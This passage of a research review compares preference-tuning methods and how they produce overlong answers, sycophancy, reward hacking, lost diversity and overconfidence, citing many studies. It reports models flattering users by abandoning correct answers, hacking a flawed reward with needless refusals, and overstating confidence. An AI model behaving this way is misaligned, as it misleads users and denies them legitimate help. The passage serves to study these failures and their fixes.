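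DPO also produces overlong responses. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and on the Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries, but the DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β made them longer still.

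#### From a small bias to a large one

The shared objective explains part of this amplification. Suppose a model gives a short and a long answer equally often, and labelers prefer the long one 55.7% of the time, as they do in WebGPT. At a β of 0.1, the ideal policy gives the long answer 91% of the time.

The learned reward can exaggerate the bias further. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average among responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues followed the reward models through training and found that the models learned little from most pairs. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The models seem to have learned a rule from a small set of easy pairs and then applied it everywhere.

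Park and colleagues found something similar in DPO's implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the DPO model's own responses, which were much longer. A developer who checked the implicit reward only on the preference data would have missed this correlation. PPO's reward model can fail to extrapolate in the same way.

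#### Changing the labels and keeping the method

The best evidence that the labels matter comes from runs that kept PPO and changed the reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, where a short refusal often wins, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the responses. They also discarded pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter responses won equally often. PPO's answers then averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

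Balancing worked less well on other datasets. On RLCD, the reward model still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, and PPO's responses shrank only from 94 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted 52.6% of choices, barely better than chance. So a reward model picks up more than how often the longer response wins, though on some datasets there may not be much else for it to learn.

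Distance from the reference model matters too, but it isn't the same thing as length. Tripling PPO's KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120 and made no real difference on RLCD. Park and colleagues separated the two more cleanly by subtracting α times a response's length from the reward before deriving the DPO loss. This adds one term inside the log-sigmoid:

α · ( length of y⁺ − length of y⁻ )

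With α at 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer starts training with an implied preference of 73% instead of 50%, so the loss pushes it up less. A winner that is 100 tokens shorter starts at 27%, so the loss pushes it up more. With this correction, models trained at a small β wrote answers about as short as those of ordinary DPO models at a β of 0.5. The corrected models had moved further from the reference model than the ordinary ones, and GPT-4 preferred their answers more often, by up to nearly 20% on the dialogue data.

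*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes more of the length bias to DPO itself and proves that its optimization is sensitive to length. This could happen because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Making every token 1% more likely adds about 1 nat over 100 tokens but 2 nats over 200, so the same per-token change has a larger effect on the longer response in a pair. A modified loss shortened responses by 10% to 40% and improved performance. This is a good reason not to treat the loss as neutral, but a loss designed to discount length will shorten responses wherever the bias came from. Sensitivity to length also doesn't favor long answers by itself. DPO can make a long rejected response less likely as easily as it can make a long preferred one more likely, so the direction still depends on the labels.

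PPO lengthened answers more than DPO did on all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets, but the optimizer may not be the reason. They didn't compare the two at the same KL divergence, and DPO's implicit reward predicted preferences less accurately than the reward model did, so DPO may have lengthened its answers less because it had learned less.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, for example by abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a regression to predict people's choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of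 the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then used best-of-n and reinforcement learning to optimize against the preference model behind Claude 2, an AI assistant from Anthropic. As they optimized harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this is because agreement is only one of several things the preference model rewards.

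A further test kept best-of-n but changed the reward by starting the preference model's input with a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n gave more truthful responses with this reward than with the original, although the sampling procedure and the preference model were the same.

#### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when agreement should increase. Let p be the probability that the reference model endorses a user's false claim. Under the ideal policy for the shared objective, that probability changes by

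p · (1 − p) · ( m₁ − m₀ ) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over its correcting responses, and Z is the usual normalizing constant. Sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny if the reference model almost never agrees with the claim, in which case there is little to amplify. Best-of-n obeys the same rule with u^(n−1), the power of the reward rank from its own formula, in place of exp(r/β).

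The two rules usually change a model's behavior in the same direction, but a few wildly overrated responses can make them change it in opposite directions. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time and corrects it the other half. The corrections all score 1, and the agreeing responses score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 10. At a β of 1, the ideal policy agrees with the claim 99% of the time, because it weights a response that scores 10 by exp(10), or about 22,000. Best-of-16 agrees only 8% of the time, because its 16 samples rarely include an overrated response.

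Most of that difference between the methods comes from how far each one moves from the reference model, rather than from how susceptible each one is. The ideal policy here is 5.1 nats from the reference model, while best-of-16 is at most 1.8 nats away. Once n reaches about 140, or 3.9 nats, best-of-n also agrees more often than the original model, and at n = 1,000 it agrees 99% of the time.

To see how often public reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made the language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This would explain why Sharma and colleagues saw changes in both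 directions. The test is a little circular, since selecting for high scores is bound to favor whatever gets high scores, but it shows that the average gap usually predicts well enough which kind of response gets the highest scores.

A PPO model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it was trained from. Shapira and colleagues didn't compare the PPO model with best-of-n at equal reward or equal KL, so the result doesn't show which method amplifies agreement more.

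#### How much was there before

Most sycophancy may start before preference tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on questions of opinion, came from a later stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

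These results are compatible with the amplification theory, which predicts increases only where the reward favors agreement. However, all three developers used DPO or a close variant, so the study did not test PPO. Much of the SFT data also came from stronger models that had been through preference tuning, so SFT could have passed on habits that preference tuning created.

The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model was already swayed by claims in the prompt, and more so if they came from a professor than from someone unreliable. Giving up an answer when the user objects but offers no reason or alternative was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. Yang and colleagues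 found that pretrained models often gave in, but their simulated users escalated from bare objections to arguments and citations. Pretrained models that yielded to those may just have been following the claims in the prompt.

### One flawed reward, three algorithms

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three related algorithms with a deliberately bad reward, whereas in most of these experiments the reward was flawed by accident. The models were versions of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, and the questions included both harmless and risky ones. A response scored +5 if it was exactly "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 if it merely contained "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise, with a deduction for long responses. Neither the image nor the question affected the score.

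Besides GRPO, they used RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the other responses in its group and, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) describes DAPO as a version of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, equal weight for every token in a group, and extra sampling when the responses to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect.

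A much larger model then judged whether each response was a case of reward hacking, such as a needless refusal. A correct refusal of a risky request didn't count. The hacking rates at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters were:

| | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

GRPO's rate stayed between 48% and 53% at all three sizes, and RLOO's between 67% and 68%. DAPO's rate was about as high as RLOO's in the smallest model but the lowest of the three in the largest. Yao and colleagues treat GRPO and DAPO as comparable at 8 billion parameters, which is sensible because a rate near 50% on 500 test questions has a standard error of about 2 points. DAPO's fall of more than 20 points is a firmer finding, and it shows the ranking changing with scale, as it did on the mathematics benchmarks.

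#### Susceptible or just fast?

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But all three algorithms they tested had the same objective. At the paper's KL weight of 0.04, a policy that fully optimized this reward would give the same refusal to almost every question. A lower hacking rate in this test means that a run had moved less far towards that policy when it stopped.

The training curves fit this interpretation. In the smallest model, RLOO gained reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. RLOO's hacking rate is nearly constant across model sizes, which could be a ceiling. A model of any size that refuses everything has a hacking rate roughly equal to the share of questions it should have answered.

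The formulas show why GRPO might be slower. Take a group of eight responses in which one is the exact refusal, worth +5, and the other seven score −1. The refusal's advantage is 6 under RLOO and about 2.6 under GRPO. Every other advantage in the group shrinks by the same factor, so the two algorithms push in the same direction, but GRPO pushes less strongly. An optimizer such as AdamW cancels part of a uniform difference in scale, but the two algorithms still weight groups differently. In a group where no response earns the +5 and the scores differ only by small length deductions, GRPO magnifies those differences until they count as much as the +5 does in other groups, so part of its training goes toward fitting noise.

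The runs also differed in how they applied the KL penalty. RLOO subtracted it from the reward, and the settings for GRPO don't include that option, so the comparison may partly reflect the difference between KL estimators. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's separate clipping limits with protecting larger models, but their settings list a single clipping range of 0.2. Something else must have caused the improvement, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

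To show that the algorithms differ in susceptibility, researchers would have to compare checkpoints at the same reward or KL divergence and find more hacking in one than in another. Yao and colleagues instead compared the algorithms after each had made two passes through the data. Speed still matters in practice to a developer with a fixed training budget, because training may well end before a slow algorithm does much damage, but a developer who trains until the reward levels off can't count on the same protection.

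#### Changing the reward instead

In other experiments, Yao and colleagues kept GRPO and varied the reward. One version scored only whether the model answered or refused, and gave a higher reward for refusing whenever a question was borderline. A second version also checked the response for words from a reference answer, which cut the hacking rate on clear-cut questions from 42.6% to 25.5% at 2 billion parameters and from 18.3% to 11.9% at 32 billion. A third version added points for mentioning objects in the image, which it checked by matching keywords. Models could fake these mentions, unlike the matches to a reference answer, and hacking went up slightly at every size.

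The same approach works on learned rewards and recent models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a relative of GRPO. After training, almost every story the model wrote contained "galactic", whatever the prompt, when the reward model had been trained on human preferences between stories. About 60% of its counseling replies began with "Okay" when the reward model had been trained on psychologists' preferences.

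They then kept the algorithm the same and had another language model read samples during training, identify habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and write penalties for them. With the penalties, the stories' final reward model score was lower (10.9 instead of 12.2), but the final score on an outside writing benchmark was higher (60.8 instead of 56.0). Early stopping can't explain the whole improvement, because the best checkpoint scored 58.9 on the benchmark without penalties and 62.1 with them.

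### When DPO lowers the response it should raise

One failure does seem specific to DPO, whose loss can make both responses in a pair less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for the drop in the preferred response's probability, and shows that the lost probability can shift to responses with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse them.

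The failures arise when the two responses in a pair are too similar. A toy model shows why. Suppose a network describes each response to an unsafe request by two numbers, for refusal and for warmth. A warm refusal is (1, 0.5), a blunt refusal is (1, 0), and a response that complies is (0, 1). The network scores a response by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results, and DPO shifts the weights in the direction of the preferred response's numbers minus the rejected one's. The table shows what happens when training widens the gap between the two log-ratios to 2 nats:

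| | Before training | Warm refusal preferred to blunt refusal | Warm refusal preferred to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm refusal | 30% | 9% | 37% |
| Blunt refusal | 30% | 1% | 56% |
| Compliance | 40% | 90% | 7% |

The DPO loss is the same in both trained cases. In the middle column, the two responses in the pair differ only in warmth, so the weights have to move a long way along that one feature. The compliant response is warmer than either refusal, so the model learns to be warm and stops refusing. In the last column, the two responses differ in whether they refuse, and even the blunt refusal, which isn't in the pair, becomes more likely.

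Real networks have thousands of such features. *Unintentional Unalignment* therefore introduces the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares a network's internal representations of the two responses to identify the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Removing pairs with high length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals, so even this failure can be prevented by changing the data without changing the loss function. Xu and colleagues also improved safety by removing pairs in which both responses were safe.

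PPO could have the same problem. If the only training pair compares the warm refusal with the blunt one, a reward model built on the same two features also learns to reward warmth, and it gives compliance the highest score. PPO would then move towards compliance too, unless other comparisons had trained the reward model to score compliance lower.

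## Training experiments on diversity and calibration

Diversity and calibration only show up across many responses, unlike padding or flattery, which a reader can spot in one. Experiments mostly find that preference tuning makes both diversity and calibration worse, whichever method the developer uses. It is less clear how much worse each method makes them, because few experiments keep the reward, the data and the distance from the reference model the same across methods.

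### Best-of-16 as a control

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first systematic comparison of diversity before and after preference tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO at a β of 0.05. They also ran best-of-16 on the SFT model, using the same reward model. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and used three metrics:

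- *Wording:* the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length.
- *Meaning:* one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are numerical representations of what they mean.
- *Logic:* a score that rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and falls when one implies another.

PPO's summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. There was no meaningful difference on the logic metric. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older open model family. The table gives results for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters. For the table's last two rows, they took one summary of each post and measured how varied the whole set was.

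| | SFT | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same post, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Same post, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Different posts, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Different posts, meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A score of 0.06 for meaning implies an average similarity of 0.94, so PPO's 16 summaries of a post were nearly the same summary.

PPO differs from SFT in using a reward model and in training the policy by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is a useful control because it uses the reward model without changing the weights. If best-of-n loses as much variety as PPO does, the reward model's preferences are probably responsible. Otherwise, the training is a more likely cause.

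With the Llama models, best-of-16's summaries were about as varied across posts as SFT's, or slightly more so, while PPO's were slightly less varied. GPT-4 also rated best-of-16's summaries above the reference summaries more often than it did PPO's. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain PPO's loss of variety across posts.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it covers only the smaller of PPO's two losses of diversity. The larger loss was among summaries of the same post, and the experiment has no best-of-16 results for that measure, which would have required 256 samples per post. The comparison across posts can't replace those results, because a model that always wrote the same summary of a given post would still write 500 different summaries of 500 posts.

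The two methods also weren't compared at the same KL divergence. Best-of-16 can move at most about 1.8 nats from the distribution it samples from, while PPO had no such limit. Theory suggests that best-of-16 would lose some variety in its outputs for each post, but far less than the OPT models lost under PPO, and that part of this gap would come from the difference in KL divergence.

Kirk and colleagues also varied β between 0.01 and 1. A heavier KL penalty made PPO's summaries of the same post less varied and generally worse. In theory, variety should have recovered, because the ideal policy moves back towards the SFT model as β rises. Something in the training process must have reduced the variety, though the experiment doesn't identify what. This is better evidence that PPO's training is at fault than the best-of-16 comparison is.

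The finding may not extend beyond summaries. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity between the methods. They suspect this is because the metrics suit outputs of about a sentence. PPO also tends to produce longer responses, which makes the scores harder to compare.

### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with their split penalty, which gives entropy its own weight α. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF with each loss, kept β at 0.1, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Both versions were trained on the same fixed pairs, so only one term of the objective differed.

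When Slocum and colleagues asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced strings that weren't words. The split penalty added variety with much less damage to the text. The researchers compared the methods on nine trade-off curves, one for each pairing of three quality measures with three diversity measures. The split penalty beat DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and on six it also beat DPO with sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

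They then trained models on UltraFeedback and gave them up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the split penalty solved 10% more than ordinary DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's result with only 84. Repeated solutions were a major reason for DPO's inefficiency, since repeating a wrong solution can't help.

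These results show that a developer can recover variety by changing only the objective. They're weaker evidence that the usual objective caused the loss of variety, because extra weight on entropy would counteract that loss almost regardless of its cause.

### Changing the pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, left the DPO loss alone and changed which responses it compares. Ordinarily, a developer who builds pairs from a model's own samples takes the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Their method works as follows:

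1. Sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A threshold ρ sets how much of the range each group covers.
3. Take the most unusual response in the top group as the preferred one, and the most ordinary response in the bottom group as the rejected one.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, it contains rare words, or another language model rates it as unusual. The method chooses the best and worst responses when ρ is zero.

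In the first test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Answers in the correct format earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 answers from each model. They counted the distinct names, cities and occupations separately and divided each count by the number of valid answers. The table shows the average of these three ratios. The starting model scored 24.1%.

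| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on valid answers | 17.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 45.0% | 54.1% |

With fresh responses and the same loss, the choice of pairs made a difference of 45.6 points. A separate reward model gave both sets of answers similar quality scores.

The starting model's score is inflated because only 45.5% of its answers were valid, and names repeat less in a smaller sample. The percentages imply about 1,390 distinct first names in 4,551 valid answers from the starting model and about 2,280 in 9,925 from offline DPO, so offline DPO may have lost no variety. Online DPO did lose some, since it produced only about 1,160 distinct names in 9,999 valid answers.

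All valid answers earned the same reward, so the target can't explain online DPO's loss of diversity. Training on fresh samples is the likelier cause. Lanchantin and colleagues note that as a model's output narrows, the responses it learns from narrow too. Theory predicted a similar effect for PPO and GRPO, but this experiment used neither and trained on a single prompt.

Training on fresh responses can also make a model's outputs more varied, as it did with Diverse Preference Optimization. It had little effect with SFT. Online training seems to amplify whatever the preference pairs favor, which can include variety.

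A second test used a learned reward and prompts asking for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At a ρ of 30%, the new method's lists were 74.6% more varied than ordinary DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 included "witness". The new method's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

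The method produces varied answers by training the model to prefer unusual ones, so it doesn't show that ordinary preference labels favor usual answers.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that ordinary labels do favor usual answers. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge them as more truthful. If raters share this tendency, the reward for a response contains a bonus for being typical:

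r(y) = true quality + α · log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and the probability under a pretrained model stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( true quality / β )

When two responses are equally good, the usual objective keeps the odds between them the same as under the reference model, π_ref. The bias raises the exponent on π_ref above 1, which shifts the odds toward the response that was already more likely. Requests for jokes and stories often have many good answers of similar quality, so the bias favors the ones π_ref was already more likely to produce.

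To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They tested whether the more familiar response in each pair, meaning the one more probable under a pretrained model, also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more familiar than the other response in its pair was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

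The effect of an α of 0.57 depends on the length of the response, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. At a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token response. For a response of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the exponent is only about 1.06. If two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, the bias moves the split to about 94/6 when they are one token long and about 61/39 when they are 100 tokens long. The measured bias could therefore matter a great deal for a name or a one-word answer, but by itself it looks too weak to make a model write the same essay every time. At a β of 0.01, the exponent for 100 tokens would be 1.57, and the effect would be much more noticeable.

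Even the estimate of α may be too high, because matching the pairs on correctness doesn't match them on clarity. Clearer responses may be both more helpful and more probable.

A second check used five pretrained models and four preference datasets. In every combination, the model gave the preferred response a higher probability in more than half of the pairs (51.6% to 61.7%). One dataset, UltraFeedback, was labeled by GPT-4, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters. However, this check didn't correct for quality, and a good pretrained model should give better answers somewhat higher probabilities anyway.

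The familiarity bias can't by itself explain why one method loses more variety than another, because the bias is in the preference labels and would affect PPO, DPO and best-of-n alike.

#### Asking for several answers

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name that needs no training. The user asks for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of asking for one joke five times. Averaged over the models tested, the diversity score for poems rose from 11.4 to 21.9, with almost no change in quality. According to the paper, the technique recovers about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity in creative writing.

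This is good evidence that tuned models keep much of the variety they no longer show by default. It is weak evidence about what caused the narrowing, since asking for a list would help whether the cause was raters, a small β or the training process. The stated probabilities may not matter much, since asking for five poems without them already raised the score to 18.3. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the original prompt did no better than asking for all the answers, and sometimes did worse. With GPT-4o, on questions that have many simple answers, coverage after 100 answers was 77.6% for the original prompt and 92.8% for the plain request.

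### How much variety is right?

Most of these experiments treat the starting model's diversity as the standard, but that model can be too uniform or too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses people as the standard instead. It divides the chance that two independent model answers to the same question match by the same chance for human answers. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means its answers match twice as often as theirs.

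They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions from three large opinion surveys, giving each model a demographic group to imitate. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 before further training. They then fine-tuned the models on people's answers, using SFT alone. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move the median away from 1. One model's median started close to 1 and rose to 2.2 on an American survey before falling back with more examples.

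On programming problems, the experiments measured diversity by the similarity of whole programs, because exact matches are too rare. Before SFT, two of the four models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, and two wrote less varied ones. SFT moved all four towards the human level.

A short inequality explains why this should happen. If p is the distribution of people's answers and q is the model's, the difference between their chances of a match is at most

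√KL(p ‖ q)

Suppose two people's answers match 30% of the time and the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's is 0.01 nats. Two of the model's answers must then match each other between 20% and 40% of the time. SFT minimizes this KL divergence, up to a constant, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the model's diversity has to approach that of the people it imitates.

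More data does not guarantee that preference tuning will produce the right amount of variety. When β is small, the target distribution is narrow, and more labels only make the estimate of it more accurate. A preference-tuned model with the wrong amount of variety may therefore need a different objective, whereas more examples may be enough to fix an SFT model.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

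Preference tuning can distort both the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and the confidence it states in words, but in different ways.

Slocum and colleagues tested calibration on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They had the model begin its response with a letter and compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D with how often the model was right. The DPO model was considerably worse calibrated than the SFT model it started from. Giving entropy more weight reduced the calibration error until it was lower than the SFT model's, and accuracy stayed about the same.

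The direction of the effect fits the odds-power formula, in which a small β turns modest preferences into near-certainty. The fit is less close than it looks, because the training pairs were general chat and reasoning responses, and the sharpening seems to have carried over to letter choices that training didn't target.

This kind of overconfidence may be fairly easy to repair. The answer is a single token, so a temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing which letter it ranks first. Slocum and colleagues note that ordinary temperature works well for this. If it can remove most of DPO's calibration error, the model still has much of the information it needs to be well calibrated.

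#### A reward for sounding sure

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and a 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, but after preference tuning, both models gave mostly high ones. The two pairs differ in their starting models and data as well as in the method, so we can't tell from them whether PPO or DPO inflates confidence more.

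To look for the cause, Leng and colleagues added a line stating a random confidence to responses from a benchmark for reward models. They then compared copies of the same response, one with a confidence between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. The implicit reward of the Tülu 2 DPO model had the same bias. Both methods can therefore learn to overstate confidence from the same flaw in the reward.

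Leng and colleagues tried two corrections to PPO. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence. It should prefer high confidence on the better response in a pair and low confidence on the worse one:

loss = −log σ( r(y⁺, high) − r(y⁺, low) ) − log σ( r(y⁻, low) − r(y⁻, high) )

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores what remains, and adjusts that score r by comparing it with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

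adjusted reward = r + 2 · ( r − r̄ ) · ( s − 0.5 )

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

Leng and colleagues tested both corrections on Llama and Mistral models with six datasets. Ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse than it was after SFT. Both corrections reduced the calibration error and either kept accuracy about the same or improved it. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered the Llama model's expected calibration error by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

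A version of PPO that saw the same requests for confidence during training but kept the original reward model was worse calibrated than PPO with either correction. Practice at stating confidence therefore wasn't enough without the change in the reward. Leng and colleagues also adapted PPO-M's approach to DPO, and again reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. The same change to the preferences helped with both PPO and DPO, which is strong evidence that the preferences cause a good part of the problem.

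However, neither correction rewards a model for honestly stating intermediate confidence. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in s, so a model maximizes its reward by stating 100% confidence when it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise. PPO-M teaches only that high confidence is better than low for good responses and worse for bad ones. The measured improvements may therefore depend on training that stops well short of the optimum. Penalizing the squared gap between confidence and correctness would give honest confidence the highest expected reward, but it requires knowing which answers are correct, and Leng and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't.

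Stated confidence may also be harder to correct after training than letter probabilities. To test how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, Leng and colleagues measured the chance that a random right answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one. Ordinary PPO lowered this chance as well. If PPO had only added two points to every rating, calibration would have suffered but the separation would have stayed the same. Once a model rates nearly every answer 9 or 10, rescaling the ratings can't recover the lost differences between answers.

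#### Matching the distance

None of these experiments compares calibration across PPO, DPO and best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n would be especially informative to include because it should change the model's stated confidence but not its letter probabilities. Suppose an SFT model rates its confidence 9 or 10 in 30% of its answers, whether or not they are right, and the reward model always prefers those answers. Best-of-16 would then return one of them 99.7% of the time. The model's weights would not change, so a developer could still read the original letter probabilities from it.

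A fair test could start from one SFT model and one set of preference pairs. Researchers would train a reward model on the pairs for PPO and best-of-n, train DPO directly on the same pairs, and add an online DPO arm to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the source of the responses. They would then compare checkpoints at about 3 nats from the SFT model, which best-of-n reaches with roughly 54 samples per question. They should measure this distance on the calibration questions, since a model can stay close to the SFT model on chat prompts and still change how it rates its confidence. The models should also explain their answers, because the best-of-n formula overstates the distance for one-letter responses.

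Correcting the preference pairs and the reward model for the confidence bias, then repeating the comparison, would help separate the causes. If the correction removed most of the overconfidence under every method, the preferences would be the main cause. If PPO were still more overconfident than online DPO at the same distance after the correction, the loss function would be the most likely remaining explanation.

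## Evidence from released models

Released models are good evidence about training at full scale, and some developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. But these models are a poor way to isolate the optimizer's effect, because each developer chooses the starting model, the data and the method together. Outsiders also don't always know which method a developer used.

### Blaming the wrong method

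*Mysteries of mode collapse* (Conjecture, November 2022) described the narrow range of outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When janus, the post's pseudonymous author, asked for a random number up to 100, the model strongly favored 97, while the original GPT-3's answers were spread fairly evenly. In the post's original title, janus attributed the narrowness to RLHF.

It was reasonable to guess that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with PPO. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, and announced that InstructGPT models were now the default in its paid service. But in a footnote, OpenAI said that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method" with the same human feedback. OpenAI later published an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of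 Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces in part. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO.

janus corrected the post. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalls discussing the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone pointing out the mistake. Narrow outputs were what people expected from reinforcement learning, so the behavior itself seemed to confirm the wrong explanation.

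Despite the correction, preferences or even reinforcement learning could still be the cause. Fine-tuning on top-rated samples is close to rejection sampling, with human ratings in place of a reward model's scores. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If some of those models had been through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior from the samples.

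The comparison with the original GPT-3 was also flawed because some of the difference could have come from pretraining. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a later model whose training data included billions of lines of source code.

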